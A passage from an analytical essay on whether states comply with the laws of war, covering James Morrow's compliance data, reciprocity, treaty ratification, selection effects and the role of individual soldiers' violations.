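The "high compliance" label is generous, since it covers the whole top row and left-hand column. In 266 of the 306 cases it covers, the side committed major violations, although infrequently. Across all 947 cases, sides committed major violations in 522, or 55 per cent. Whether the record looks good depends on whether a few murders of prisoners in a long war count as the ordinary failings of a decent army or as a breach of the law.

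Including chemical and biological weapons also raises the overall rate of full compliance. Neither side violated the rules on these weapons in 79 of 102 pairs of enemies, and they account for about 172 of the 385 cases of full compliance. Without them, the share of full compliance falls from 41 to about 29 per cent. In some of those 172 cases the government chose not to use weapons available to it, but in others it had none.

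### Why the scores cannot show who answered whom

Each side has one score for its whole war with a given enemy. The gas war of 1915 and 1916 had a clear order, beginning with the German attack at Ypres, but the data contain only one number for Germany's conduct toward France and another for France's toward Germany. If both numbers were 12, a reader could not tell which side had started or whether either had reacted to the other.

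Morrow would have preferred a dated list of every violation so that he could trace each response, but he concluded that nobody could compile one for even a small set of wars. As a partial substitute, he and Jo recorded the date of each side's first known violation, using the last day of the month when they could find only the month. The earliest North Vietnamese atrocity against civilians that they could verify in the Vietnam War dates from December 1967, and Morrow writes that he would be surprised if it was the first. A date that is months too late can reverse the apparent order of violations. Even a correct order is weak evidence of retaliation, since the second side may have been about to break the rule anyway.

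If each side reacts to the other, A's conduct is partly a cause and partly an effect of B's, so a simple comparison will overstate how strongly A responds to B. Morrow therefore predicts B's score from other facts about the war and uses the prediction in place of the real score. This removes the overstatement but makes the estimates less precise, so he reports both methods and looks for results that appear in each. In *Patterns of Compliance with the Laws of War during the Twentieth Century*, Morrow (2014) first asks the modest question of whether the two sides' compliance moves together, which is what these data can show.

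### Counting dead civilians instead

Other researchers have measured one outcome, the killing of civilians, instead of judging compliance broadly. *Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco 2006) estimates how many enemy civilians each state killed on purpose in wars between states from 1900 to 2003. The estimates include indirect deaths, such as those from starvation under a blockade, as well as deaths from shooting and bombing. They distinguish a state that killed 1,000 civilians from one that killed 100,000, though both may fall at the same level on Morrow's scale.

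They treated coalitions and large wars differently from Morrow. When one state controlled a coalition, as the United States did in the Gulf War, they used only that state's treaty commitments, whereas Morrow averages those of the members. They divided the two world wars into separate fronts because different states did most of the fighting in different regions. This gave the world wars more weight, so they repeated the analysis without those wars, and their results held.

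Alexander Downes, another political scientist, recorded only whether a state had victimized civilians. Estimates of wartime deaths are often rough, and it is easier to be sure that a government starved a city than to know how many people died there. However, this measure counts every case equally, regardless of the number of deaths. Downes also left out states that he judged unable to kill enemy civilians. Valentino and colleagues included them and controlled for military strength instead, because they thought that nobody could judge this ability objectively. The two studies agree on most points, but Valentino and colleagues could not explain the disagreements because the datasets differ in too many ways.

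The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a research project in Sweden, counts deaths from what it calls one-sided violence. Christoph Dworschak and Hyunjung Park describe this count in a post for Articles of War's *Beyond Compliance Symposium* (2024). It begins in 1989 and covers civilians whom governments or rebel groups killed directly and intentionally in conflicts within states. Unlike the count by Valentino and colleagues, it includes killings by rebels and excludes deaths from starvation. If an army besieged a town, shot 200 civilians and starved another 5,000, the toll would be 200 by Uppsala's definition and 5,200 by that of Valentino and colleagues.

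Uppsala's count is of little use for studying the wars in Morrow's data, because it covers a different kind of conflict and overlaps with them for only three years. It is more useful for recent conflicts, most of which take place inside a single state. Chilton criticizes Morrow's book because of this shift toward conflicts within states, and thinks the book may explain the last century better than the present one.

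### False positives, false negatives and silence

A count of civilian deaths measures violations accurately only if every recorded death was unlawful and every unlawful death was recorded. Dworschak and Park call a lawful death in the data a false positive and a violation missing from the data a false negative. The law does not forbid all civilian deaths. If an army bombs a weapons factory and kills ten people living nearby, the attack may be lawful, provided that it was proportionate and the army took feasible precautions. If the army could easily have attacked at night, when the streets were empty, but did not, it may have broken the law without meaning to kill anyone.

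Both the Uppsala team and Valentino and colleagues try to exclude accidental deaths, often relying on news agency reports to decide which deaths to exclude. This removes many lawful deaths, but also those from the careless attack in the second example. Some lawful killings remain, because an attacker may foresee civilian deaths and still act lawfully. Valentino and colleagues never claimed to make legal rulings, and Dworschak and Park point out that the Uppsala team didn't either, but other scholars turned their counts into measures of compliance.

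Some researchers reduce false positives by counting only mass killings, since armies rarely kill very large numbers of civilians lawfully. Thresholds vary, and one is 50,000 deaths. Suppose a government kills 60,000 civilians in one war, comes under foreign pressure, and kills 40,000 in the next war in many small attacks. A study using that threshold would record a mass killing only in the first war, and might conclude that the pressure had made the government obey the law. Dworschak and Park warn that governments may deliberately stay below the threshold, and that nobody has systematically studied how the choice of threshold affects accuracy.

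Unreported violations affect every measure, including Morrow and Jo's. Researchers infer compliance from the absence of known violations, and a clean record may only mean that witnesses died or that nobody looked. Random gaps would mostly blur the results, but gaps that are correlated with the factor under study can bias them. For example, neutral camp visits under the 1929 convention made abuses by states that had ratified it more likely to come to light, while other states could keep their camps closed. Ratifiers could then look worse than they were, and a study might miss a real effect of the treaty. The bias can also run the other way if governments that care about their reputation both ratify treaties and try harder to hide what their armies do.

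## Does ratification matter, or only when both sides ratify?

Morrow's theory predicts that enemies will keep the rules best, and follow each other's conduct most closely, when both have ratified the treaty. He has tested this on successive versions of his compliance scores. *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow 2007) found that joint ratification strengthens reciprocity, whereas a state's own ratification changes its conduct only if it is a democracy. According to Chilton's summary, Morrow's 2014 book finds that joint ratification makes restraint more likely, but that when restraint fails, it also makes one side's violations more likely to bring violations from the other. The detailed tables in the 2009 draft chapters show that the result depends heavily on which cases Morrow compares.

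### Do enemies behave alike?

The draft chapters that IILJ posted set each side's level of compliance beside its enemy's on the same issue area. Each column below takes the cases in which the enemy behaved at one level and gives the share in which this side behaved at each level:

| This side's conduct | Enemy: full (391 cases) | Enemy: high (421) | Enemy: low (194) | Enemy: noncompliance (60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
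| Full compliance | 69% | 25% | 7% | 3% |
| High compliance | 27% | 52% | 39% | 37% |
| Low compliance | 4% | 18% | 41% | 40% |
| Noncompliance | 1% | 5% | 12% | 20% |

The two sides are at the same level in 580 of the 1,066 cases (54 per cent) and within one level of each other in 990 (93 per cent). Each pair of enemies appears twice, once from each side, so the table describes 533 pairs.

Some of this agreement would arise by chance. If each side's level of compliance were unrelated to its enemy's, and each level were as common as it is here, about 33 per cent of cases would match and 78 per cent would be within one level. The 54 per cent that match are therefore better evidence than the 93 per cent within one level. Of the 135 pairs in which both sides complied fully, 79 concern chemical and biological weapons, which many of these states may never have had. Without those 79 pairs, 46 per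 cent of cases match, still well above the 33 per cent expected by chance.

The two sides' compliance matched least when the enemy behaved worst. In 60 cases the enemy abandoned the rule altogether, and the other side did the same in only 12. Morrow concludes that reciprocity in war is not tit-for-tat. Some of the sides that held back could do little to retaliate. Ethiopia had too few aircraft to respond to Italian bombing in 1935, and North Korea could not respond to the bombing of its cities. Others chose restraint, as the United Nations forces in Korea did in their treatment of enemy wounded. Morrow counts about seven such cases and infers that armies rarely stay restrained when the enemy commits frequent major violations.

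Enemies could also behave alike because compliance varies by issue. If nearly everyone refrains from using gas and nearly everyone mistreats civilians, the two sides' scores will agree on both issues even if neither side is responding to the other.

### Ratifiers and non-ratifiers

A plain comparison finds almost no difference between states that had ratified the relevant treaty and states that had not. The table covers the 947 cases that rest on evidence:

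| Level of compliance | This side ratified | This side did not | Both ratified | Not both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 41% | 40% | 42% | 39% |
| High | 32% | 32% | 34% | 30% |
| Low | 20% | 22% | 17% | 24% |
| Noncompliance | 7% | 5% | 7% | 6% |

Realists such as Mearsheimer would expect a result like this. Morrow gives two reasons it might hide a real effect. If joint ratification makes each side readier to answer violations, it should prevent some violations and make others spread, and an average can hide both effects. The groups also cover different mixes of subjects. No treaty on aerial bombardment ever came into force, so every bombing case counts as unratified, and armies followed the rules on bombing more closely than those on prisoners or civilians. He therefore uses a statistical model that holds several factors constant at once.

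### Measuring the response to the enemy

The model is an ordered probit, a standard method for outcomes that can be ranked but have no exact distances between them. It assumes that each side has an unseen score for how badly it behaves, which is a weighted sum of measured facts plus a random part that follows a bell curve. Three cut-off points divide the score into the four levels of compliance, and the weights and cut-offs are chosen to best fit the recorded levels. The facts include the enemy's conduct, ratification by one or both sides, type of government, relative power, the issue area, battle deaths per 1,000 people, and who started and who lost the war. Morrow lets the weight on the enemy's conduct depend on whether both sides ratified.

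In the version of Morrow's model that gives more weight to better-documented cases, a side's score is the sum of its measured factors plus a random part with a standard deviation of 1. A score above 2.17 means low compliance or worse. A side whose measured factors add up to 1.5 has a 25 per cent chance of scoring that high. If the enemy's conduct then drops by one level, through clearly illegal violations that its government ordered, the chance rises to 42 per cent without joint ratification, which adds 0.47 to the sum, and to 54 per cent with joint ratification, which adds 0.77.

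The draft estimates that when an enemy's conduct falls from high compliance to noncompliance, a side's own conduct worsens by 28 to 162 per cent more under joint ratification than without it. An endnote breaks this down with slightly different figures. Compared with pairs in which neither side had ratified, the response under joint ratification is 26 per cent stronger for democracies and 43 per cent stronger for other states. Compared with cases in which only the responding side had ratified, it is 162 per cent stronger for democracies and 117 per cent stronger for other states.

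The larger figures are hard to reconstruct from the weights Morrow prints. His model has no separate term for how a lone ratifier responds, and ratification alone lowers a nondemocracy's score by only about 0.01. A nondemocracy that ratified alone should therefore respond almost exactly like one that did not ratify, yet the endnote implies a response about a third weaker. Chilton complained that even skilled readers would struggle to follow how the book tests its hypotheses, and the draft has the same problem. The comparison with pairs in which neither side ratified is easier to trust, and it suggests a gain of a quarter to two-fifths.

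In the model, stronger states commit more violations than weaker ones, but this difference almost disappears when both sides have ratified. Joint ratification also makes full compliance somewhat more likely, although Morrow calls this deterrent effect small. Signing a treaty without ratifying it makes no measurable difference, which fits his view that ratification is the act that enemies take seriously.

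### Separating cause from response

The ordered probit overstates the response because each side may be reacting to the other. Morrow's remedy is to replace the enemy's real score with a predicted one. This requires an instrumental variable, a factor that affects the enemy's conduct but is not a reaction to this side's conduct. The enemy's form of government is one example, since a state does not become a democracy because of how the other army treats prisoners.

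Morrow uses the full scale from 1 to 16 in this method, called two-stage least squares. When the enemy's predicted score worsens by three points, this side's score worsens by about one point on average and by about two under joint ratification, which he reads as a doubling of the response. He ran 12 such tests, with different treatments of weak evidence, and found a positive, statistically significant response in each.

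That is fair evidence that the bias did not create the whole pattern, but the doubling is less certain. Morrow had too few instruments to estimate both responses in one model, so the two figures come from separate models. One assumes the same response in every pair of enemies, and the other assumes no response unless both sides have ratified, so neither directly compares pairs where both sides ratified with other pairs.

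The instruments are also valid only if the enemy's characteristics affect this side's conduct solely through the enemy's conduct. The enemy's battle deaths are probably among the instruments, since Morrow uses the enemy's values of the variables in his main model, and they may fail this test. A war that kills a large share of one side's population may embitter both armies regardless of how the enemy behaves. The enemy's type of government could also matter directly if soldiers see a democratic opponent as less threatening.

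All these results also look more certain than they are, because the 1,066 cases are not independent of one another.

### When only one side has ratified

Morrow also adds the two sides' levels together, so each pair of enemies has a total from 2 (both comply fully) to 8 (both abandon the rule). The total averages 4.23 when only one side had ratified, 3.78 when both had and 3.74 when neither had. The two sides' conduct also differs most when only one had ratified, by an average of 0.66 of a level, compared with 0.50 for the other two groups. The draft concludes that one-sided restraint is "not a good thing".

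If treaties help by creating shared expectations, enemies without a treaty should comply less than enemies with one. The 3.74 is awkward for this view because it shows them complying equally well. Part of the explanation is what Morrow calls noise, meaning violations by individuals, or misread acts, that hide whether the other side means to comply. Noise is low for gas, armistices, aerial bombardment and conduct at sea, where commanders control the means of breaking the rules, and high for civilians, prisoners, the wounded and cultural property, which any soldier can harm.

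Low-noise issue areas have better compliance records, and they make up 72 per cent of the pairs in which neither side had ratified but only 40 per cent of those in which both had. The next table therefore separates low-noise issue areas from the rest, with the number of pairs in brackets. Morrow does not report the averages for one-sided ratification within each group, but they can be calculated approximately from his other totals.

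| Average total (higher is worse) | Neither ratified | Only one ratified | Both ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-noise issue areas | 3.21 (119) | 3.20 (43) | 2.84 (104) |
| High-noise issue areas | 5.09 (47) | 4.93 (63) | 4.40 (157) |
| All issue areas | 3.74 (166) | 4.23 (106) | 3.78 (261) |

Within each group, enemies that had both ratified did best, and one-sided ratification was no worse than none. In Morrow's own model of the totals, which controls for noise, power and battle deaths, joint ratification is also associated with clearly better totals, and one-sided ratification with a small improvement that could be due to chance. The draft's remark about one-sided restraint is therefore based on the uncontrolled comparison.

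Morrow also compares pairs whose violations were equally clear in law. Where violations were definitely illegal, the average is 4.49 with joint ratification and 4.97 with none, and the less clear cases differ in the same direction. This control is weaker than the one for noise. The gravest violations tend to be the most clearly illegal, so holding clarity constant also removes part of the variation he wants to explain.

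The low-noise issue areas seem to offer the best evidence that ratification prevents violations. When both sides had ratified, both complied fully in 59 of 104 pairs (57 per cent), compared with 44 of 119 (37 per cent) when neither had. Once either side broke a rule, the averages were almost identical, at 3.93 and 3.92. Morrow infers that joint ratification on these issues discourages the first violation but doesn't limit the damage afterwards.

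Aerial bombardment accounts for all of that 20-point gap. It makes up 80 of the 119 pairs in which neither side had ratified, and both sides complied fully in only 20 of those 80. On the other three subjects, enemies that had not ratified complied fully in 24 of 39 pairs, or 62 per cent, slightly more than under joint ratification. Their average total is 2.84, the same as for enemies that had both ratified. The contrast between bombing and gas may still be evidence about the value of having a treaty at all, but it can't show what ratification adds.

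The simple tables thus link joint ratification to fewer violations mainly on the high-noise subjects, where the unratified group has only 47 pairs. The main probit model gives stronger evidence because it estimates a separate average for each issue area. When Morrow removes bombing from the model, joint ratification is still associated with fewer violations, before any response to the enemy is taken into account.

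One-sided ratification may do so little because a ratifier had no obligations under the 1907 and 1929 treaties to an enemy that had not joined them. A state that treated such an enemy badly might still have been keeping its commitments, so the weak result is poor evidence against Franck. Under the all-parties clause of 1907, even two ratifiers could have no treaty obligations to each other, yet Morrow counts them as jointly committed.

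### Would they have behaved well anyway?

None of these tests randomly assigns treaties to states. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states mostly comply with the agreements they join, but argued that this reveals little about the power of treaties, because states often write and join agreements that require little beyond what they would have done anyway.

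von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, compared the problem to a drug trial in which patients choose for themselves whether to take the drug. If mostly sick people take it, a later comparison with the healthy people who refused will say little about whether it works. She studied Article VIII of the treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), whose signatories promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions such as imports. Her data covered up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that went on to sign had already changed their behaviour. Beginning about four years before signing, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent.

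She then estimated the decision to sign and later conduct together, so that unmeasured causes of signing, such as a government's commitment to open markets, could also affect conduct. Selection accounted for 31 to 95 per cent of the treaty's estimated effect in an ordinary model. In the first year after a country lifted its restrictions, signatories were 13 per cent less likely than others to restore them. After that, the treaty made almost no difference. She concluded that Article VIII mainly screens countries, since the IMF urges them to sign only when they are ready to comply.

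Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. Governments that don't intend to comply will avoid the trouble of joining, and those that do join stake their reputation on complying. A government might even lift its restrictions because it is preparing to sign, in which case the treaty caused that early change too.

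They also disputed von Stein's statistics. Her model included a marker for the years after signing, which predicts signing perfectly and so prevents the method from reaching correct estimates. When they reran the model without the selection correction, the estimated effect in the first year rose only from 9.8 to 13.7 percentage points. Most of the gap between her result and the earlier one therefore came from other choices, such as how to account for time.

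Their own test paired new signatories with countries that did not sign but had the same record of restrictions over the previous four years and similar wealth, trade and signs of political will, such as openness to foreign capital. Of 66 new signatories, between 42 and 47 had a suitable partner. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely than their partners to restrict payments. The margin of uncertainty ran from 4 to 43 points, so the effect could be small. They acknowledged that pairing can't remove differences nobody has measured.

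The effect of ratification is harder to isolate for the laws of war. The IMF checks a country's policies before encouraging it to sign, but a government can ratify a convention on prisoners without showing how it treats them, so any screening has to come from governments declining to join. Researchers can observe payment restrictions every year, before and after signing. They can see how a state treats enemy prisoners only when it is at war, so the before-and-after comparison at the centre of the IMF debate is seldom possible.

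Morrow's results weaken the simplest version of the selection argument, in which humane governments ratify and then behave as they would have anyway. If that were true, ratifiers should treat every enemy better, whether or not the enemy had ratified. Morrow finds that the conduct of nondemocracies changes only when the enemy has ratified too. Democracies behave better after their own ratification, so the simplest version could still be true for them.

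A selection effect could still operate on pairs of enemies. Two states that have both ratified a convention may also have similar armies, similar training or a history of dealing with each other, any of which could make restraint easier even without the treaty. Morrow's controls do not measure them.

Morrow's data suggest that his model omits something of this kind. A side that behaved worse than the model predicted in one issue area tended to do so in others, and the link was statistically significant for 15 of the 28 pairs of issue areas. Some lasting trait of governments or armies therefore affects conduct, and it may affect ratification too. When one side's conduct in one area was compared with its enemy's in another, only five of the 28 pairs showed a link. Two of those ran in the wrong direction, and about three would appear by chance. The scarcity of links between enemies fits Morrow's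 claim that sides answer violations in the same issue area and don't spread retaliation to others.

Research on which states ratify adds to the concern. In his 2012 article *Regulating Conflict*, Wallace examined how long states took to ratify the 1949 Geneva Conventions and the two 1977 Protocols, up to 2000. States that had fought wars in the previous ten years were less willing to ratify, whether they had won or lost. He argues that such governments want to keep their freedom of action for the next war. He gives the example of the American refusal to join the first Protocol, a decision influenced by the fighting in Vietnam.

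If he is right, many states that don't commit to a treaty expect to need the freedom to break its rules. Comparing them with ratifiers would then make the treaty look more effective than it is. But his evidence concerns the treaties of 1949 and 1977, while many of Morrow's cases come from the world wars and earlier treaties. This pattern may not hold for the states that ratified the treaties of 1907 or 1929.

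Morrow claims that seeing that an enemy has ratified changes conduct, but this remains unresolved. States respond more strongly to each other's conduct when both have ratified, which is consistent with the claim, but the same pattern would appear if the states that ratify are the ones most inclined to reciprocate.

### A signal that everyone has sent

Joint ratification may achieve less now than it did in the world wars. Chilton notes that 196 countries have joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions. When every state has ratified, joint ratification no longer distinguishes opponents who are willing to comply from those who are not. Most of these ratifications are also decades old, so they are weak evidence of present governments' views. Chilton suggests that campaigners should put more effort into negotiating new treaties, for example on drones or cyberattacks, because the bargaining would show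 which limits governments accept now.

Leaving a treaty also gives other states new information. In 2025 and 2026, several states that border Russia left the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines. Russia had never joined, so they had been lone ratifiers facing a possible enemy. Morrow's theory implies that such a commitment is fragile, because nothing in the treaty gives the lone ratifier reason to expect restraint in return.

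The departures don't settle whether treaties constrain states, though. Russia was already outside the convention when these states joined it, so one-sided ratification can't by itself explain why they left when they did. Downs and colleagues could argue that the ban was easy to accept only while the states had little wish to use mines. Simmons and Hopkins could reply that a government indifferent to its promises would have stayed in the convention and laid the mines anyway. Both readings fit the decision to leave, but neither predicts how these states would use mines in a war, which is the conduct that Morrow's scores measure.

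## What happens when soldiers break the rules on their own?

Those scores include acts that governments did not decide on. A soldier may loot a house or shoot a wounded man against orders, and an artillery crew may hit a hospital it could not see. In the draft chapters that IILJ posted, Morrow quotes a 1920 history in which James Garner explained why gunners in the First World War hit hospitals. Flags were not always visible, buildings often stood near the front, and gunners sometimes believed the enemy was misusing the red cross. The other side saw only the damage and had to guess whether anyone had ordered it.

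When enemy soldiers break the rules, a state may have to guess whether their government ordered it, and the two cases call for different responses. If the government ordered the violations, the state has to change that government's mind, but if the soldiers acted on their own, it has to persuade the government to train and punish them. Treating every crime as policy may start a spiral of retaliation that neither government wants, while letting crimes pass may leave enemy commanders with no reason to control their troops.

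### How one mistake starts a feud

In a simple model, two armies face each other repeatedly, and in each round each army either keeps a rule or breaks it. Each starts by keeping it and then copies what it last saw the other do, a strategy called tit-for-tat. But each army misreads the other 5 per cent of the time, mistaking compliance for a violation or the reverse. A round is worth 3 to each army if both comply and 1 if both violate. If only one violates, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

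Suppose army A keeps the rule in round 10, but army B misreads this as a violation. In round 11 B breaks the rule, while A, which saw B comply in round 10, keeps it. In round 12 A retaliates, and B, which saw A comply in round 11, goes back to keeping the rule. They continue to take turns breaking it, each believing that it is only answering the other, until one of them makes another mistake, which takes about ten rounds on average. If that army mistakes a violation for compliance, both return to keeping the rule. If it mistakes compliance for a violation, both break the rule in every round until the next mistake.

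Call c the chance that an army keeps the rule in one round. The other army will keep it in the next round if it reads compliance correctly or misreads a violation, so the chance becomes

0.95c + 0.05(1 − c) = 0.05 + 0.9c.

The chance that each army keeps the rule starts at 1, falls to 0.67 after ten rounds and 0.56 after twenty, and settles at 0.5, although neither army ever wanted to break the rule first. All four combinations of moves become equally common, and the average score drops from 3 to 2.25.

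The result is the same if the armies see perfectly but their soldiers do the opposite of what the strategy requires 5 per cent of the time. In a real war, however, soldiers commit crimes against orders far more often than an enemy mistakes a massacre for good conduct. If neither army ever mistakes a violation for compliance, no feud ends by accident, and compliance falls to 36 per cent after twenty rounds and eventually to zero.

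### Forgiveness, thresholds and clear lines

An army can limit the damage by ignoring some of the violations it thinks it has seen. The table shows what happens in the original game, with errors in both directions, when both armies do this at random:

| Share of apparent violations ignored | None | One third | One half |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often each army keeps the rule | 50% | 92% | 95% |
| Average score of each army | 2.25 | 2.91 | 2.95 |
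| Score of an enemy that always breaks the rule | 1.20 | 2.47 | 3.10 |

Ignoring a third of apparent violations repairs most of the harm, and an enemy would still do worse by breaking the rule every time than by obeying it. If an army ignores half of them, constant violation leaves the enemy better off than restraint (3.10 against 2.95), so the threat of retaliation no longer deters it.

If each army instead retaliates only after two apparent violations in a row, a false alarm requires two consecutive misreadings, a 1 in 400 chance. Both armies then keep the rule in more than 99 per cent of rounds. But an enemy that knows this can break the rule every second round, almost without punishment, and average about 3.8.

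Clear rules reduce misreading. If the error rate falls from 5 to 1 per cent, armies that ignore a third of apparent violations keep the rule 98 per cent of the time instead of 92 per cent. Under plain tit-for-tat, compliance still falls to half eventually, but more slowly. After twenty rounds it is 83 per cent instead of 56 per cent.

Clear rules also have gaps, as Germany's use of gas cylinders at Ypres showed, and two sides may understand the same limit differently. In the Falklands War of 1982, Britain declared a 200-mile zone around the islands in which it would attack Argentine ships. On 2 May a British submarine sank the cruiser *General Belgrano* outside the zone, killing more than 300 sailors. The ship had orders to stay out of the zone, and its crew had reason to think they were safe. The lawyer Howard Levie judged the attack lawful because the ship threatened the British task force.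 Morrow adds that no treaty obliges a state to create zones in which enemy ships are safe.

Morrow expected armies to respond more firmly to clearly illegal acts than to doubtful ones. He found that clarity strengthened the response only when the two sides had not both ratified the treaty. When both had ratified, only ten cases involved violations whose illegality was in real dispute, so there were few doubtful cases to compare with the clear ones. He later treats the finding as general support for clear legal lines, which is more than it shows.

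### Which rules armies keep best

If noise from individual violations undermines restraint, armies should comply best with rules that few people are able to break. Morrow's ranking of the issue areas from best to worst compliance closely follows the order from fewest to most people able to break the rules. The last column gives the two sides' combined total, and higher totals mean worse compliance.

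| Issue area | Who can usually break the rule | Pairs of enemies | Both complied fully | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | High command | 102 | 77% | 2.49 |
| Armistices and ceasefires | Local commanders | 34 | 38% | 3.29 |
| Conduct on the high seas | Ship captains | 50 | 24% | 3.56 |
| Aerial bombardment | Pilots and their commanders | 80 | 25% | 3.39 |
| Cultural property | Any soldier | 33 | 3% | 4.18 |
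| The wounded | Any soldier | 59 | 3% | 4.24 |
| Prisoners of war | Any soldier | 85 | 7% | 4.64 |
| Civilians | Any soldier | 90 | 2% | 5.09 |

The ranking comes from the model that controls for ratification, power and other factors, so bombing falls below the high seas even though its average is slightly better. In that model, a side's conduct is about one full level worse on civilians than on chemical weapons, and no other factor has a larger effect.

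Chemical weapons are the clearest case of central control. Soldiers can't release gas unless their commanders issue it, so the enemy can infer a good deal about those commanders' intentions from a gas attack. The record also suggests that states either obey the rules on these weapons completely or break them badly. In the nine pairs where both sides broke the rules, the average total was 5.89, worse than the 5.39 for pairs in which both sides mistreated civilians. Nine pairs is a very small sample, but the pattern is plausible because a government that has decided to use gas has little reason to use it sparingly.

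Part of the gap between the top and bottom of the table comes from how Morrow and Jo treated missing evidence. They counted it as full compliance for gas but never for civilians, prisoners or the wounded. Chemical weapons still rank first and civilians last when Morrow leaves out the assumed violations, but that ranking includes the gas cases where compliance was assumed.

Military usefulness can't explain the ranking as a whole. If it did, armies would keep the rules that hinder them least and break those that hinder them most. Killing wounded men or wrecking churches seldom wins a battle, while bombing cities and sinking merchant ships can badly weaken an enemy. Yet armies kept the rules on bombing and the sea better than those on the wounded and cultural property.

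Calculation of advantage helps to explain which states break a rule. Morrow examined 17 cases in which one side was the first to commit frequent major violations, early in a war, although his model predicted restraint. In 11 of them, he judged that the violator would gain even if its enemy replied in kind. Japan used gas in 1937 against China, which had none. In 1914 France interned about 45,000 enemy civilians, far more than the number of French citizens Germany could have interned in return. Nine of the 11 cases concern gas, bombing, war at sea or armistices, where commanders control the means of breaking the rules, which suggests calculation of advantage matters most there. However, Morrow made these judgments knowing how the wars had gone, and an advantage is easier to see afterwards.

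The level of detail in the law does not explain the ranking either. No treaty on bombing ever came into force, while the 1929 convention made the rules on the treatment of prisoners among the most detailed in the laws of war, yet prisoners rank next to last. A long treaty may even lower the score, because it gives an army more rules to break.

The victim's ability to hit back is an alternative explanation that is harder to rule out. Troops under gas attack may have gas of their own, but civilians, prisoners and wounded soldiers can rarely defend themselves. The rules that any soldier can break mostly protect such people, so the data can't separate the two explanations.

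### Crimes by soldiers and crimes by governments

Violations by individuals are common, but they are seldom the worst. Of the 562 cases in which a side broke the rules, Morrow attributes exactly half to soldiers acting on their own and half to a decision by the state, or a probable one:

| | High compliance | Low compliance | Noncompliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations by individuals (281 cases) | 67% | 32% | 1% |
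| Violations ordered by the state (281 cases) | 42% | 37% | 20% |

States ordered the violations in 57 of the 61 cases of noncompliance. The coders may have inferred some of these orders from the scale of the crimes, since a massacre that goes on for months looks like policy, and this could have inflated the count. Still, an army seems unlikely to abandon a rule altogether while its government seriously tries to enforce it.

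Armies responded to violations by individual soldiers about as strongly as to those a government had ordered, and perhaps slightly more strongly. Morrow suggests that retaliation can push a government to discipline its troops but will rarely change the mind of one that has chosen to break the rule. The finding could also mean that the two sides were feuding, with each retaliating for individual soldiers' violations as though the other government had ordered them.

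Noise should also make the two sides' conduct match less closely. The average gap between them is 0.45 of a level on the four issue areas that commanders control and 0.61 on the other four, but this difference depends on the pairs in which both sides complied fully. Where at least one side broke a rule, the gap is 0.84 in the areas commanders control and 0.64 in the others, so the match is closer where noise is high. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it looks, because two armies caught in a feud break the rule equally often over a long war, and scores for the whole war would show them behaving alike.

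### Keeping retaliation to one subject

Compliance would be much more fragile if breaking one rule released the enemy from all of them. Suppose the armies in the game have eight rules, and in each round they misread each other on any given rule 5 per cent of the time. If they treat the rules separately, a false alarm on one leaves the other seven alone. If an apparent breach of one rule leads them to break all eight, there is a 34 per cent chance in a round that a false alarm will cause them to do so.

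Morrow argues that the laws of war provide "firewalls" between subjects, and his data contain few signs of retaliation crossing them. The strongest link he found was the opposite of retaliation, since where one side treated cultural property unusually badly, the other tended to behave unusually well at sea. Morrow calls this evidence weak, because the test can detect only regular patterns and would miss individual cases. In one such case, Japanese officers answered bombing by killing prisoners. Japan's Enemy Airmen Act of 1942 had made air raids on Japan punishable by death, and officers at Fukuoka beheaded 17 captured American airmen on the day Japan announced its surrender.

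Within a single army, violations spread from one subject to another, mainly inside two groups. The first is bombing, chemical weapons and the war at sea, and the second is civilians, prisoners and the wounded. Morrow argues that a government that has openly broken a rule whose observance it controls centrally has little reputation left to protect on other such rules, and that an army that loses discipline tends to mistreat everyone in its power.

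### Truces in the trenches

Soldiers who act on their own sometimes fight less than their governments want. On quiet parts of the Western Front in the First World War, British and German units tacitly agreed not to shoot to kill. The British sociologist Tony Ashworth documented these truces in 1980 from the diaries, letters and memoirs of men in nearly all of Britain's 57 divisions. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made them famous as an example of cooperation without trust. In *Excerpts from The Evolution of Cooperation*, he describes small units facing each other in one place as playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They would face the same men the next day, unlike the soldiers in Morrow's battlefield model, who never meet the same enemy twice.

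These truces also had to survive attacks that the local troops had not intended. Axelrod recounts an episode in which shells landed on the British during a calm spell, and a German soldier climbed up to shout an apology and blame the Prussian artillery. This gave the British a reason not to retaliate against his unit. Commanders at headquarters wanted the fighting to continue, but they couldn't easily tell real shooting from shooting meant to miss. Axelrod attributes the end of many truces to raids on enemy trenches, which commanders could verify from the casualties and prisoners.

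The statistician Andrew Gelman rejects the game theory in this account. In *Methodology as ideology* (2008), he argues that the soldiers were generally not in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because holding fire immediately reduced their own risk. A soldier who shoots may draw fire, so he does better to keep quiet whatever the enemy does, and no threat of retaliation is needed to restrain him. On the website Good Authority, Gelman notes that the political scientist Joanne Gowa made the same point in a 1986 review of Axelrod's book.

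Gelman's explanation is simpler and probably covers many quiet days, but it does less to explain why units answered an attack and then stopped. Seiyama (2018), in *How Was the Cooperative Relationship in Trench Warfare Brought about?*, points out that snipers and artillery sometimes attacked and the other side retaliated, but the soldiers kept this from escalating. Plain tit-for-tat predicts a long feud after each incident. The soldiers' behavior looks more like the forgiving version of the game, since they punished some attacks and let others go.

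### Training and discipline

An army can also reduce noise by keeping its own soldiers within the rules. Ricardo Sanchez, an American general who commanded in Iraq, recalled a mentor's estimate that about 10 per cent of soldiers could turn criminal without training, discipline and leadership. Retaliation can weaken that discipline. An American commander in the Iraqi city of Baquba told a journalist that he limited even non-lethal force against civilians, partly because he feared his men would get out of control. A government that orders reprisals runs the same risk, because its soldiers may go further than ordered.

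The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has twice studied what restrains fighters. The first study, *The Roots of Behaviour in War* (Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard, 2004), stressed obedience to authority and conformity with the group. It led the ICRC to press armies to write the law into doctrine and training and to punish breaches. The study also advised teaching the rules as a legal and political matter, not a moral one, on the ground that moral values shift with the reasons for a war.

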